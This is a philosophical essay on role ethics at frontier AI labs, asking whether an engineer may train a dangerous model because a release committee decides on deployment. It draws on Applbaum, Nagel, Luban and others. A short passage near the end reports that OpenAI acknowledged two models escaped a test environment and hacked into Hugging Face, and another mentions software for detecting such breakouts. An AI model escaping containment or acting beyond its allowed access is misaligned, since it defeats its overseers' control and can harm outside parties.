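# Institutional legitimacy and role-based permissions in frontier AI labs

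## Roles, permissions and the division of moral labor

Role ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that studies how a job or office changes what its holder may and must do. Defense lawyers keep murderers' secrets, soldiers kill, and tax officials take money from unwilling people. Most people accept some of this conduct but would condemn it in someone who didn't hold the position.

At frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, builders research, train and engineer a model. Deployers decide whether to release it, to whom and for what use. Some deployers work inside the lab, and others, such as a government customer, are outside it. Builders sometimes answer moral criticism by pointing to this division of roles. Many theories of professional ethics accept that answer only if the institution that assigns the roles is justified or legitimate, a requirement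 one can call the institutional condition.

Suppose an engineer at a frontier AI lab is helping to train its next model, and test results have persuaded her that there is a serious chance criminals will use it to break into hospital systems. The patients in those hospitals neither work for the lab nor buy from it, and nobody will ask them about the release. She keeps training the model anyway. When a friend asks how she can, she answers that release is for other people to decide. A committee she doesn't sit on makes that decision.

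Current and former employees of real labs have voiced similar worries. Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman (2026), in *Gambling with our lives*, reported on a researcher who had just quit Anthropic and who said that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all". IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* relays an Axios story, based on more than two dozen sources, in which staff at both labs call some unreleased models too dangerous to release. Some of them wanted new training to stop.

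Her answer also has parallels elsewhere. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), drawing on Widder and Nafus's 2023 interview study of AI engineers, observes that people in a modular system take responsibility only for the components they directly control. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said something similar to his staff about the US Defense Department's use of the company's models. "You do not get to make operational decisions," he told them, according to NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*. Business Today's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman addresses staff over Pentagon deal* (2026) dates the meeting to March 3. Here the whole company was in the engineer's position, and the Pentagon was the deployer. But Altman was describing who has the power to make decisions, and his reported remarks do not settle whether people without that power are free of blame for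 supplying the tool.

### What her answer could mean

When the engineer says that others decide on release, she is describing how the lab works. To draw a moral conclusion from this, she has to add a premise, and there are several she could choose.

She may be claiming a role permission, which is a moral permission, based on one's role, to do what would otherwise be wrong. On that claim, she has done nothing that needs forgiving and can continue with a clear conscience, because she works in an arrangement where someone else is responsible for release. A hobbyist who trained the same model alone and handed it to a stranger would be doing wrong.

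Or she may mean something stronger, that she has to do it. A role obligation is a duty someone has because of their role, and hers might be to train the model well, report what she finds and keep out of the release decision. *Ethics for Adversaries* (Applbaum 2000), a study of lawyers, politicians and other professionals who harm people in the line of duty, separates the claim that a role's rules require some conduct from the claim that morality requires the person in the role to obey those rules. Anyone can check the first claim in a job description, but it does little to justify the conduct, since a hangman's job has rules too. The second would do much more to justify it, but no job description can establish that claim.

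People whose role obliges them to do something are also protected from criticism they would face if the role only permitted it. Russell (2025), in *Balancing, Shielding, Filtering*, discusses the tobacco lobbyist in the film *Thank You for Smoking*, who charms talk-show audiences out of their worries about cancer. Russell grants for the sake of argument that the lobbyist's role is legitimate and that he acts within its rights. But nobody makes him use those rights to the full, so his critics may still despise him for doing so. Similarly, if the engineer's role merely allows her to disregard the hospitals, her friend can fairly ask why she does, but if it obliges her to, the friend should ask whoever designed the role.

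The remaining possibility is that the engineer has an excuse, which reduces her blame but leaves the act wrong. Perhaps she is junior, and her manager has shown her only half the test results. Nagel's *Ruthlessness in Public Life* allows for a version of this excuse, in which an institution's moral defects can absorb part of the responsibility of someone who acts through it. Nagel adds that the excuse weakens as the person's power and independence grow. By that test, a conscript has a stronger excuse than a defense secretary, and an engineer who could quickly find work at several rival labs has a fairly weak one.

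A lab employee can't easily claim both a permission and an excuse for the same work. A permission requires an institution good enough to grant one, while Nagel's excuse requires an institution bad enough to have drawn her into wrongdoing. She would have to tell her friend that the lab has a responsible release process and also that it is too dysfunctional for anyone to blame her. An excuse is also poor guidance for the future, because it applies to what she did under pressure or in ignorance. Once she knows that what she did was wrong, the excuse gives her no reason to do it again.

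### The moral division of labor

Her best hope of a permission lies in the idea of a moral division of labor, in which each role attends to some moral considerations and leaves the rest to other roles. Applbaum credits the phrase "ethical division of labor" to Nagel's essay, which Nagel wrote with the Vietnam War in mind. Robert McNamara and McGeorge Bundy, two of the officials he held responsible for the worst of that war, had gone on to run the World Bank and the Ford Foundation, respectively. Nagel suspected that few former anti-war demonstrators would feel more than mild discomfort on meeting such men, because their offices seemed to insulate them from responsibility for what they had done. He thought that people badly exaggerate this insulation, but he wanted to find out how much of it is real.

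Nagel's account starts from two concerns within morality, one with what will happen and one with what one is doing. In private life the second concern sets firm limits, so that nobody may rob a rich man to feed a poor one. Public institutions have no private lives to protect, they act for masses of people, and they divide a single act among many officials. Nagel concludes that they may give more weight to results than individuals may, as long as they treat people impartially and respect some limits on means. On this view, a government may withhold part of the rich man's salary and pay it out as welfare. Different officials can also look after different parts of morality. A legislature can pursue good results fairly freely because courts enforce constitutional rights against it.

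Nagel warns that someone who looks at a single role may mistake its boundaries for the boundaries of public morality, when those boundaries usually presuppose a larger structure and would be illegitimate without it. Without courts, for example, a legislator could no longer say that rights are another institution's responsibility. Accepting a post also cannot create an unlimited obligation. A man who signs a contract as a Mafia hit man acquires no duty to kill indebted gamblers. Nagel's main subject is the state, and he extends his remarks "in some degree" to universities, political parties, charities and revolutionary movements. Extending them to a company that sells access to AI models requires further argument.

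In one Canadian case, the labor does seem to have been properly divided. In November 2007 Linda Keen, president of the country's nuclear safety regulator, kept a reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, shut because its cooling pumps lacked earthquake-safe emergency generators. The reactor produced isotopes for medical scans and cancer treatment, and hospitals began to run short. Ministers pressed her to reopen it. She put the risk of a major failure at one in a thousand, a thousand times what international standards tolerate, and said that her commission had no authority to consider isotopes. Parliament then passed emergency legislation to restart the reactor, and Keen thought it had every right to do so.

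Russell sides with Keen, even assuming that Parliament struck the better balance. He argues that a safety regulator who trades safety off against everything else defeats the point of having one. He uses the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's term and says Keen had an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons, however weighty.

The engineer would like to be in Keen's position, but hers is only partly similar. Parliament knew about the isotopes and could act, and Russell says that one might judge Keen differently if lawmakers had been unable to respond quickly. The engineer relies on the release committee in the same way, so her answer works only if the committee has the test results and weighs the danger to the hospitals. If it considers only revenue and launch dates, nobody is weighing that danger. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, 2025) gives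 some reason to worry about this. It describes how AI supply chains, the networks of outsourced models, data and tooling behind many products, lack the safeguards that would let people identify, isolate and easily correct failures. Hopkins argues that because people set these chains up on purpose, they could design them to take account of the risks.

The two mandates also have opposite effects, since Keen's made her stricter about nuclear risk than someone weighing all the considerations would have been, while the engineer's makes her laxer about the risk that she herself creates. Patients went without scans because of Keen's strictness, but Parliament could end the shortage with a vote. If the engineer's laxity leads to an attack on a hospital, no committee can undo it.

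Nagel's essay also describes a wider division of labor, between society and the individual. Impartial institutions look after the general good, which leaves people free to get on with their own lives. Lechterman's *AI Governance and the Institutional Division of Labor* applies this wider division to AI. On the traditional view in political philosophy, principles of justice and democracy bind the major institutions of society and reach companies only through the rules those institutions make. AI makers then have no duty to promote justice or seek democratic input, and might even be usurping a public task if they tried. Opponents reply that AI is now so embedded in economic and political life that the principles should apply to its makers directly. Lechterman holds that the traditional theories need at least a major revision. The dispute affects whom the engineer can mean by "other people",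 who may be her lab's committee or the legislators who were supposed to write rules for it.

### What she may ignore, and what she may do

Even a well-designed division of labor leaves two things to explain, which Applbaum treats as separate problems. The problem of restricted reasons is to explain why someone in a role may, when deliberating, ignore or discount considerations that are good moral reasons for everybody else. The problem of permissible violation is to explain why someone in a role may treat people in ways that would otherwise wrong them.

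Applbaum argues that roles restrict the reasons their holders may act on in two ways. A role releases its holder from the broadest concerns, which is how a prosecutor and a defense attorney can both be right to pursue opposite aims. It also rules out the holder's personal convictions, so that any competent person in the post would act the same way. The engineer's role, as she describes it, excludes both the hospitals and her own opinion about them.

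Defenders of such restrictions say that the system as a whole accounts for the considerations each person leaves out. The strongest version of this claim is that things go best when everyone pursues narrow aims. A weaker version is that if some people pursue narrow aims, as soldiers and lawyers do, then everyone should. Applbaum reads James Madison as making the weakest claim, that a good constitution anticipates the damage partisans do and neutralizes it.

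Each of these defenses needs a mechanism for raising the considerations that a person in a role leaves out. In a courtroom, the opposing lawyer raises them. Builders and deployers at a lab are not opponents in that sense, so if a builder keeps quiet about the hospitals, nobody else has the job of speaking up for them unless the lab has created that job. The defenses also have to get from "it would be good if people reasoned narrowly" to "this person should reason narrowly", and Applbaum doubts that they can. He points out that a society may benefit from containing many conflicting beliefs, but that gives nobody a reason to adopt a false one. Likewise, it may be good for labs to employ engineers who do not try to veto releases, but a particular engineer may still have no reason to disregard what she believes about a model.

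Even if she solves the problem of restricted reasons and may leave the hospitals to the committee, she still has to show that she may help make the thing that harms them. Applbaum illustrates the difficulty with two imaginary societies. In Badland, everyone pursues private advantage and harms others whenever no penalty deters them. Avarice talks Bully into buying a worthless painting, Bully dumps toxic waste near Cutthroat's backyard, and Cutthroat refuses to repay a loan from Avarice. With strict enough rules, Badland might be a just society, but its people would still be vicious.

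People in neighboring Roland have the same desires as people in Badland, but they never act on their own behalf. Each appoints a trustee and serves as trustee to somebody else. Comity sells Arista's worthless painting to Bono, believing that she owes Arista the best price. Arista lobbies for a law that will let Bono dispose of his poisons quickly, at some risk to Comity's health. Bono exploits the legal system to get Comity out of her debt to Arista. The people of Roland pride themselves on their virtue, though they cause exactly the same harms as the people of Badland.

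Applbaum calls this the problem of hired hands: how can anyone have an obligation to do for a client what it would be wrong to do for oneself? A promise to the client doesn't create one, because a promise to wrong a third person has no moral force, whether it comes from a contract killer or a contract liar. Comity could instead redescribe her act by saying that she was "fulfilling professional responsibilities", or that the trustee made the sale and she, the person, did not. The engineer could similarly say that she improves a training process and the lab releases models. Applbaum replies that the old description stays true alongside the new one. The engineer is also making a tool that she expects criminals to use against hospitals, and the patients can object to what she does under that description.

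So acting for someone else does not by itself justify an act. Something else might, such as a fair scheme from which everybody gains, but the engineer has a weaker claim to that defense than Comity does. Everyone in Roland whom a trustee harms also has a trustee, whereas the patients may have nobody at the lab who acts for them. The engineer is, however, less directly involved in the harm. Comity herself cheats Bono, while the harm the engineer fears depends on the committee's decision and then on a criminal's. That distance may make the engineer's training of the model less wrong, or not wrong at all, but it would do the same for someone who held no role.

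### The argument in steps

The case for or against her permission can now go into numbered form.

1. Without her role, it would be wrong for the engineer to train this model.
2. A role can license an otherwise wrongful act only if the institution that defines the role is justified or legitimate.
3. The lab's split between builders and deployers meets that condition, or it does not.
4. So the engineer has the role permission, or she lacks it.

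Premise 2, the institutional condition, closely resembles the legal philosopher David Luban's chain of justification from act to institution. The premise includes both justification and legitimacy because the moral case for an institution can be stronger or weaker, while an institution usually either has or lacks legitimacy, the standing to operate or to decide for others.

In step 4, if the split fails the condition, she lacks the permission, because premise 2 makes the condition necessary. If the split meets the condition, she still needs the further claim that a good enough institution is sufficient to license an act like hers. Applbaum would be hard to persuade of this, since he concludes that institutions ordinarily cannot create permissions to do what morality otherwise prohibits. Russell is more generous, since he thinks a legitimate role can entitle or even oblige its holder to set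 aside some strong moral reasons, though never all of them.

If premise 3 fails, the engineer loses a defense, but this does not show that she acts wrongly. Suppose a man fishing from a riverbank produces a license that turns out to be forged. He has lost his defense, but he may not have needed a license to fish there. Similarly, if the lab turns out to be neither justified nor legitimate, the engineer is in the same position as a private person who trained such a model, and her critics still have to establish premise 1. They have to say how likely the harm is, how much her work adds to it, what good the model would do, and what would happen if she stopped.

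An engineer at a frontier AI lab might defend her work by saying that someone else would do it if she stopped. Applbaum distinguishes this claim from the stronger one that someone else would do it more viciously. His example is political smear campaigns, where he thinks the weaker claim may be true but justifies little, while the stronger would justify much but is false. An engineer who trusts her own lab to be more careful than its rivals is making the stronger claim, and she needs evidence about the rivals to support it. A hobbyist working in a garage could make the same argument, so whether or not the defense succeeds, it doesn't depend on her role.

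Her answer also assumes that a model can do harm only after its release. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI has acknowledged that two of its models escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another company's AI platform. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". If the engineer's model did harm during a test, she could not shift responsibility to the committee, because it would not yet have had anything to decide.

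## Why a role alone cannot license a wrong

Louis XVI appointed Charles-Henri Sanson executioner of Paris, and Sanson served the old regime for decades. He kept his post after the Revolution began, adopted the guillotine, executed the king, and during the Terror executed members of each political faction as it lost power. Applbaum reconstructs this career and assembles the most plausible defense Sanson could have offered. It closely resembles how politicians, bureaucrats, lawyers, business executives and journalists defend their own work.

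Sanson did the same job when he executed people whom royal judges had condemned, when he executed the king, and when he executed revolutionaries who had wanted the king dead. He would have been doing the same job if a later government had sent him people for going to the wrong church. If his role was enough to license any of these executions, it was enough to license all of them. Few people will accept that, and anyone who draws a line somewhere is relying on something other than the role.

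Sanson's work was the same whether he was the King's Executioner or Citizen Sanson. Only the government behind the post had changed. His defender might say that these were different roles because he served different masters, and perhaps only one of them could license a killing. A defender who says this already accepts that the license depends on the institution.

Or the defender might look at the people on the scaffold, and say that Sanson did right when he executed murderers and wrong when he executed people for being on the losing side. This is a more serious rival to the institutional condition, because it puts the weight on the justice of each sentence and ignores the quality of the regime. However, a Parisian who beheaded the same murderer in his own kitchen would have committed a murder himself. Sanson had an order from a court that had tried the case, and the man in the kitchen did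 not. A rigged trial would not have given Sanson that advantage, so even the guilty prisoner's case leads back to an institution and to how good it is. (Readers who think all executions wrong can run the argument with a jailer.)

Roles are also easy to create. Applbaum defends what he calls practice positivism, the view that the rules of a role are whatever they are and need not be morally decent. There can be roles that a person performs well only by being bad. If three burglars appoint a fourth as lookout and write down his duties, he has a role in the ordinary sense. If roles alone could license wrongs, the burglars could license theirs by assigning one another roles. Anyone who wants to avoid this result without accepting the institutional condition has to find the license elsewhere, perhaps in a promise, in someone's consent, or in a new description of the act.

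### Promises and consent

An engineer at a frontier lab has signed an employment contract, and people should generally keep their promises. But a contract killer's promise doesn't bind him, and philosophers disagree about why such promises fail and which others fail too. *Consent to Unjust Institutions* (van der Vossen, 2021) lays out the main positions as they apply to governments. John Rawls held that consent to an unjust institution is void from the start, as an extorted promise is. A. John Simmons replied that people can make binding promises to bad characters. For example, someone who promises to meet a villain for lunch has to show up. On Simmons's view, a promise to an unjust institution creates a real obligation, which must be weighed against the duty to fight injustice.

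If promises carry weight in this way, they could outweigh the reasons against a small wrong, and van der Vossen thinks this would permit too much. He imagines a government that charges every citizen a dollar to enrich the president. Each payment does so little harm that a promise of obedience would outweigh it, so the citizens would all be obliged to support a serious abuse of power. The example also applies to a large lab, where hundreds of people may each contribute a little to a dangerous model. If each contribution does too little harm to outweigh an employment contract, the whole staff is obliged to build the model.

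His other example is a bank robbery. Andy promises Ben half the loot and then runs off with all of it. Ben would have a right to half the money if the promise had bound Andy, but he has no claim to any of it because it belongs to someone else. Andy therefore doesn't need to weigh Ben's claim against the bank's before he gives the money back. Van der Vossen concludes that people can bind themselves to unjust institutions, but that the obligation does not extend to doing injustice. Everyday promises have limits too. Someone who promises to help fix a friend's car has to hand over the wrench when asked, but can refuse to buy an expensive new part.

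On this account, the engineer may owe her lab a good deal, whether or not the lab is justified. For example, she should probably give proper notice before she leaves. But she can't promise away the safety of hospital patients, just as Andy couldn't promise away the bank's money.

Her own consent to the job doesn't justify harming patients either, though it may explain why she has no complaint about the long hours. The patients' consent would matter, as a boxer's does when his opponent hits him, but nobody has asked them. Applbaum points out, in discussing political smears, that people can expect bad treatment without consenting to it. In the same way, hospital managers may well expect criminals to attack their computers without consenting to the attacks. Applbaum finds that arguments from consent, including tacit consent, either fail to justify harsh tactics or need conditions that real institutions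 are unlikely to meet.

*The adversary system excuse* (Luban, 2007) quotes Samuel Taylor Coleridge's remark at table in 1831 that an advocate has no right to do for his client what the client, in his own conscience, has no right to do for himself. A contract can pass a permission from one person to another only if the first person has it. If the lab may expose the hospitals to this risk, perhaps it can authorize its engineer to help, but otherwise her contract does not justify her actions to the patients. The defense from contract therefore depends on what the lab is entitled to do, and her critics will ask where that entitlement comes from.

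### Redescribing the act

The engineer's claim that she merely improves a training process is a modest version of the bolder view that practices create new kinds of action, which can be judged only by the rules of the practice. For example, nobody can steal second base outside a game of baseball, and stealing it is not theft. Applbaum summarizes the view as "There is no otherwise." If lawyering is like that, a lawyer's actions don't exist outside the practice of law, so it makes no sense to ask how her role can permit what would otherwise be wrong.

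A lawyer who defeats a claim for a just debt by pleading that the deadline for suing has passed does something nobody could do without a legal system, since the law created both the deadline and the plea. But the debtor really did owe the money, and the creditor goes without it because of what the lawyer did, so any wrong here does not belong to the law alone. If the lawyer then blames the law, we have to ask whether it is a good law. It may be, since deadlines keep people from suing over events that nobody can remember, but a lawyer who argues this is defending the institution.

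Applbaum answers the bolder view as he answered Comity, the trustee in Roland, by saying that the old description stays true. A company that declines to perform a contract has also broken a promise. A lawyer who deliberately gets a jury to believe what she knows is false may be advocating zealously, but she is also lying. Sanson carried out sentences by cutting people's heads off. The base runner is innocent of theft because nobody has lost any property, whatever baseball calls the play. One can often check a professional's description by dropping the profession's vocabulary and seeing whether anyone still has a complaint.

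Employees may still choose the most harmless true description of their work. Pauer-Studer's *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* discusses two cases from the philosopher Christopher Kutz. In one, an engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines. In the other, Miriam, a researcher who leans toward pacifism, works in a university lab funded by the Defense Department, where she helps develop technology that will probably end up in weapons. "I only work in the lab," she says. Kutz answers that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project, and that the best explanation for even her disclaimer is that she has accepted she is involved.

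Pauer-Studer finds this answer too psychological, because some people deceive themselves so thoroughly that they feel no strain between what they do and how they describe it. She asks instead whether the description is coherent given the organization's rules and aims. A basketball player can commit fouls and remain a player, but not if he rejects the rules of basketball. Similarly, someone whose job exists to serve an organization's aims can't coherently describe the job as unrelated to those aims.

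The AI engineer's description looks incomplete by this standard. Frontier labs pay people to improve training runs in order to produce better models to release or use. This doesn't yet make her complicit, since the lab may have good aims and pursue them decently. But she has to defend those aims as well as her own task, and describing the task more narrowly doesn't do that.

### Luban's chain of justification

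A professional who admits what she is doing can still try to justify it by the good it serves. David Luban's *Lawyers and Justice* (1988) gives this defense a definite structure. Wasserman (1990), in *Should a Good Lawyer Do the Right Thing?*, a critical review essay on the book, quotes its four steps, which go roughly as follows:

1. The institution is morally good.
2. The structure of the institution requires the role.
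3. The role's obligations are essential to the role.
4. The obligations require the act.

*Institutional Morality* (1996) similarly derives the morality of office-holders from the purpose of the institution they serve. But a gang has a purpose too, and one could derive a lookout's duties from it in the same way. Luban's first step addresses this problem by checking whether the institution does any good before considering what it needs.

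Luban illustrates the chain with a logistics officer for a famine charity like Oxfam. To get food to a starving village, she needs trucks from a powerful local boss. She overhears him sending a man to commit a murder that night. He realizes she has heard and tells her she won't get the trucks if anyone warns the victim. If she stays silent, she can defend herself step by step. Her silence gets her the trucks, getting trucks is her job, the charity needs someone in that job, and the charity saves a great many lives. On Luban's account, these considerations together outweigh what she owes the victim.

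Luban then puts a team of anthropologists in the same village and has a researcher keep the same silence for the sake of the team's work. The steps connect as well as before, but the good that is meant to justify the institution is now a contribution to anthropology, which isn't worth a man's life. The two cases together show why the excuse can be only as strong as the institution's justification.

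Luban thinks that even when the chain holds, the person in the role has to weigh the reasons that come down it against the ordinary moral reasons for breaking the role. He rejects the older view that a desirable role gives its holder an exclusionary reason to ignore moral objections to what it requires, and he thinks only a moral prig or a monster could always live by it. He calls this view "my station and its duties," after the philosopher F. H. Bradley.

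His main legal example is the Lake Pleasant case. A man on trial for one murder told his lawyers about two other victims, teenagers who were still listed as missing. The lawyers photographed the bodies and told nobody, while the families went on hoping to find their children alive. Luban's argument starts with the lawyers' silence, which their duty of confidentiality required. Confidentiality is essential to the defense lawyer's role, because nobody can defend a client who is afraid to talk. The adversary system in turn requires zealous criminal defense, and in criminal cases it does positive good by deliberately overprotecting individuals against a far more powerful state. Because this justification for the system is so strong, Luban thinks the lawyers' silence can be excused.

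Suppose that in a civil case over a boundary, a factory owner tells his lawyer that chemical drums are leaking into the well of the neighbor who is suing him, and the lawyer keeps quiet. Civil clients also need lawyers they can talk to, so the lower steps of the chain look much the same, but the top step, the justification of the adversary system itself, is weaker. In ordinary civil cases, Luban finds only a pragmatic justification for that system, which is that a society with America's history and values has no better way of resolving disputes. By the same reasoning, he thought West Germany should keep its inquisitorial system. An argument that supports two opposite systems equally well is a reason to leave both in place, but it does very little to justify the lawyer's silence while the neighbor drinks from the well.

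An institution can therefore be worth keeping without being good enough to excuse much wrongdoing. Wasserman allows that sustaining a mediocre institution may have considerable value if replacing it would cause distrust and disruption. But that value is at stake only when the act in question threatens the institution, and one lawyer's warning about some drums does not threaten the civil courts. A company whose best defense is that its rivals would be worse is in much the same position.

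Wasserman accepts most of what Luban says about the adversary system but doubts that even a very good institution licenses much. The famine officer's silence secures the trucks, but the Lake Pleasant lawyers' silence achieved nothing comparable. Criminal defense needs a general practice of keeping clients' secrets, but it would have carried on as before if these two lawyers had discreetly tipped off the police. Wasserman thinks Luban conflates the practice, which the institution needs, with the single act, which it doesn't. On his view, the chain of justification is more useful to a legislature deciding whether lawyers should have a strict duty of confidentiality at all. The legislature has good reasons to make the duty strict, such as the danger that lawyers who could make exceptions would make too many. A lawyer can take those reasons into account, distrust her own judgment accordingly,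 and still conclude that speaking up this once would do more good than harm.

If Wasserman is right about this, a good institution may not be sufficient to license a wrong, but it could still be necessary, and premise 2 is only about necessity. Another of his points does threaten the premise. If the Lake Pleasant lawyers got their client to confide in them by promising secrecy, he says, they had to keep quiet whether or not the rule of confidentiality had a strong justification. Ordinary duties to keep promises and protect vulnerable people can often justify a painful act that a weak institution prescribes.

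That seems right, but in such a case the reason to keep quiet comes from the promise. A friend who had made the same promise to the murderer would have the same reason. The lawyers' promise is also easier to justify keeping than a contract killer's, since they withheld help from the parents but did not kill anyone. If the parents had a right to be told, the promise would be as doubtful as Andy's promise to Ben. The engineer is in a worse position than the lawyers, because her contract commits her to making the thing she expects criminals to use.

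She can still try to justify her work with Luban's chain. She would have to show that the lab does enough good to set against the danger to the hospitals, that it can do this good only if builders leave release decisions to others, and that her obligations require her to train this particular model. Wasserman would then ask whether her refusal would reduce that good at all.

### Whether a role can bind from within

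Luban justifies roles from the outside, by what their institutions achieve, but people seldom think about their own roles this way. A daughter visiting her father in the hospital doesn't first ask whether the family is a beneficial institution. Michael Hardimon took such experience seriously in "Role Obligations" (1994), arguing that the moral force of a role obligation comes from the role. For roles that people are born into, he added the condition that they would accept the role on reflection. Simmons replied in "External Justifications and Institutional Roles" (1996) that an institution's assignment of a duty is only a social fact, and that the duty has no moral force unless a moral principle from outside the institution supplies it.

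They disagree more about what makes role duties binding than about whether a role can license a wrong. Anyone judging whether a role is acceptable has to consider what it does to other people, and Sanson could have identified completely with his work without being able to justify it to the people he executed. Hardimon also denies that institutional roles give people comprehensive moral guidance, and Moreau agrees in *Morality and Role Obligations*. So a daughter or an executioner may have duties from outside the role that forbid what the role demands.

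Moreau poses a stronger challenge to the institutional condition. She argues that institutions can create real moral obligations even when they are unjust, because they change people's positions relative to each other. An army, for example, gives an officer command of her soldiers, tells her things about the mission that it doesn't tell them, and expects them to obey her completely. She therefore owes them special care for their safety, and she can't hand that duty to someone else just because they are better placed to fulfill it. Moreau thinks the officer has this duty even if the army is unfairly organized and its cause is unjust. If the officer decides that the war is wrong and stops fighting, she still has to get her soldiers to safety, see that they have supplies, and explain her decision to them.

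The philosopher Judith Andre, whom Wasserman quotes, makes a similar point about parents. Particular children depend on their particular parents, whether or not the family is a good institution. Simmons could accept both examples and say that the obligation in each comes from a general duty to protect people who depend on us, which also holds outside armies and families. Moreau would answer that the army created the dependence and made this officer responsible for it.

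Whoever is right about the source, the officer's duty is a duty of care toward people in her power. It does not permit her to shell a village in an unjust war to make her soldiers safer. Moreau holds that a role's demands are moral obligations only if they are compatible with respecting everyone's life as equally valuable. She says she is unsure where that limit falls, but shelling the village doesn't look like a borderline case. The cases that trouble her are mostly ones in which a role's demands on its holder are excessive, as when a culture expects women to bear children for the community.

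Parents are harder to reconcile with premise 2 because they seem to have a role permission that doesn't depend on a justified institution. Even if the family is an unjust institution, a father may carry his screaming child to bed and a passing stranger may not. But the child's need for care explains the permission, and an aunt who had taken over the child's care would have much the same one. The role mostly determines which adult has it. The father also overrides the child for the child's own sake. The engineer can't claim to act for the patients' sake, because they gain nothing from being easier to attack.

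If Moreau is right, the engineer may still have obligations to people who depend on her, even in a lab that ought not to exist. For example, if she is the only person who understands the software that detects when a model is trying to break out of its test environment, she probably shouldn't quit without teaching someone else to run it. But that obligation doesn't permit her to train the next model.

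## Justified and legitimate institutions

Under the institutional condition, a role can license a wrong only if the institution behind it is justified or legitimate. An institution can have one of these qualities without the other, so the engineer's lab may have only one of them. The condition's wording suggests that either would be enough.

Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, distinguishes justifying a state from showing that it is legitimate. Justifying a state means showing people who would rather not have one that states of this kind can behave decently and that people have good reason to prefer them to no state. Showing that a state is legitimate means showing that it has a right to impose duties on particular people and make them comply. Simmons defends John Locke's view that this right comes only from those people's free consent, and he compares the state to a business.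 An insurance company can be efficient, charitable and cheap, and everyone may be glad it exists, but it has no right to bill people who never bought a policy.

He makes a similar point about the minimal state that the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick defended, which protects everyone and does little else. If outsiders set up such a state by force, it might do exactly what Nozick recommended and still have no better right to enforce justice than a group of locals.

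An institution can also be legitimate and do its work badly. A properly elected town council may spend the road budget on a fountain. The residents have good reason to complain, but most people would say that the council was entitled to decide and that nobody may withhold taxes in protest. But a symposium post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians points out that showing a state is legitimate does not show that everything it does is permissible.

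Immanuel Kant thought that one argument could show the state to be both justified and legitimate. He held that people cannot securely enjoy their rights without a state, so everyone has a duty to join one and obey its laws. Simmons replies that Kant never properly explains why this gives anyone a duty to obey the particular state they live in. Even if Kant is right about states, his argument depends on their being indispensable to the secure enjoyment of rights, and few people would say the same of AI labs.

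Suppose the engineer's lab is about to make drug discovery much faster. That helps to justify the lab, but it doesn't show that a private company has the right to decide how much danger hospitals should live with. On Simmons's account, an institution can also be legitimate toward some people and not others. The lab may therefore have authority over the engineer, because she signed a contract, but not over hospital patients, who didn't.

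### Balancing

Whether someone working at a lab needs it to be justified or legitimate depends on how her role changes what she may do. Russell compares three models. On the balancing model, a role gives its holder additional reasons, which she weighs against all the reasons she has as a person. In *Freedom and Constraint in Legal Ethics*, Luban (1990) proposes that people considering breaking a role obligation should compare the damage this would do to the institution's mission with the good it would accomplish. The role's reasons therefore weigh more when the institution does more good and the act contributes more to that good. On this model, an institution's justification matters, but its legitimacy makes no separate difference.

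Linda Keen was the regulator who kept the Chalk River reactor shut. Gary Lunn, the minister of natural resources, wrote to her that he doubted she had the "fundamental good judgment" her job required. After someone leaked the letter, she accused him of improper interference, and the government soon removed her from her post. Lunn said she had shown a "lack of leadership". The House of Commons had already voted unanimously to restart the reactor. If its members correctly weighed the isotope shortage against the risk of an accident, as Russell assumes, then a balancing theorist seems to have to agree with Lunn, because Keen had the same facts and should have reached the same result.

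A balancing theorist could reply that other reasons favored Keen's refusal. Parliament could act within weeks, and a country gains a lot from having a regulator that is independent of ministers. That reply may well justify her decision, but it doesn't justify her claim that her commission couldn't consider isotopes. On the balancing model, she should have considered them and found that her independence outweighed them.

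The Lake Pleasant case, which Russell calls the Buried Bodies Case, raises a similar difficulty. Frank Armani and Francis Belge were defending Robert Garrow, who had told them where he hid two of his victims. Parents who knew Armani personally came to him for information. The lawyers suggested to prosecutors that they could help with two unsolved murders in return for a lighter sentence, but the prosecutors refused. Armani and Belge kept the secret until Garrow confessed under cross-examination. Russell thinks that an anonymous tip to the police would probably have done very little damage to legal defense as an institution, so by Luban's test the lawyers should probably have sent one.

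Some people will accept that conclusion. Others object that lawyers who reason this way are no longer thinking as lawyers, and that their role no longer affects their decision. Luban revised his view to treat role obligations as presumptions that only particularly strong outside reasons can defeat. But the reasons for telling the parents what had happened to their children were very strong, so the revision may not change the verdict. Russell also doubts that a view with such presumptions is still a balancing view.

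Nick Naylor, the tobacco lobbyist in *Thank You for Smoking*, seems a much easier case for the balancing theorist. He tells his son that multinational corporations deserve a fair defense, just as murderers do. But helping a cigarette company make more money does little good, so his role carries little moral weight, and he should resign or start doing his job badly. Russell thinks this conclusion is too hasty. Naylor represents a lawful business and works through democratic procedures, and his role is legitimate because those institutions are, even if lobbyists exploit unfair advantages within them. Russell thinks this should make some difference to how people judge Naylor, but it makes no difference on the balancing model.

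### Shielding

The legal ethicist Tim Dare gives legitimacy far more importance. *Robust Role-Obligation* (Dare, 2016) develops what he calls the indirect approach and Russell calls the shielding model. On this view, ordinary morality matters when people ask whether a role should exist and what its rules should be. Once the role is legitimate, outside reasons, however strong, no longer bear on what its holder should do in it. She must follow its rules even if they are unwise or unfair, though she can campaign to change them. The model requires the institution to be legitimate, but beyond that it doesn't matter how well justified the institution is.

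Michael Quinlan, a senior British civil servant, gave an example that makes the view attractive. Someone asks a cabinet minister, an opposition politician, a civil servant and a media commentator whether the prime minister is doing a good job. The minister has to say yes, the opposition politician has to say no, and the civil servant has to refuse to answer. Only the commentator is free to say what he thinks. Quinlan thought it silly to conclude that the commentator or his profession is more moral than the rest.

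Moral disagreement is another reason to want people to stick to the rules. If lawyers act on their own ideas of justice, a client's rights depend on which lawyer he happened to hire. Simon (2015) groups Dare with several theorists of legal ethics who start from moral pluralism, the fact that people hold different moral views. He says that a central theme for some such theorists is that concerns about justice must give way to the needs of social order. That may be reasonable when the rules are decent, but a person harmed by a bad rule gets nothing in return for that harm.

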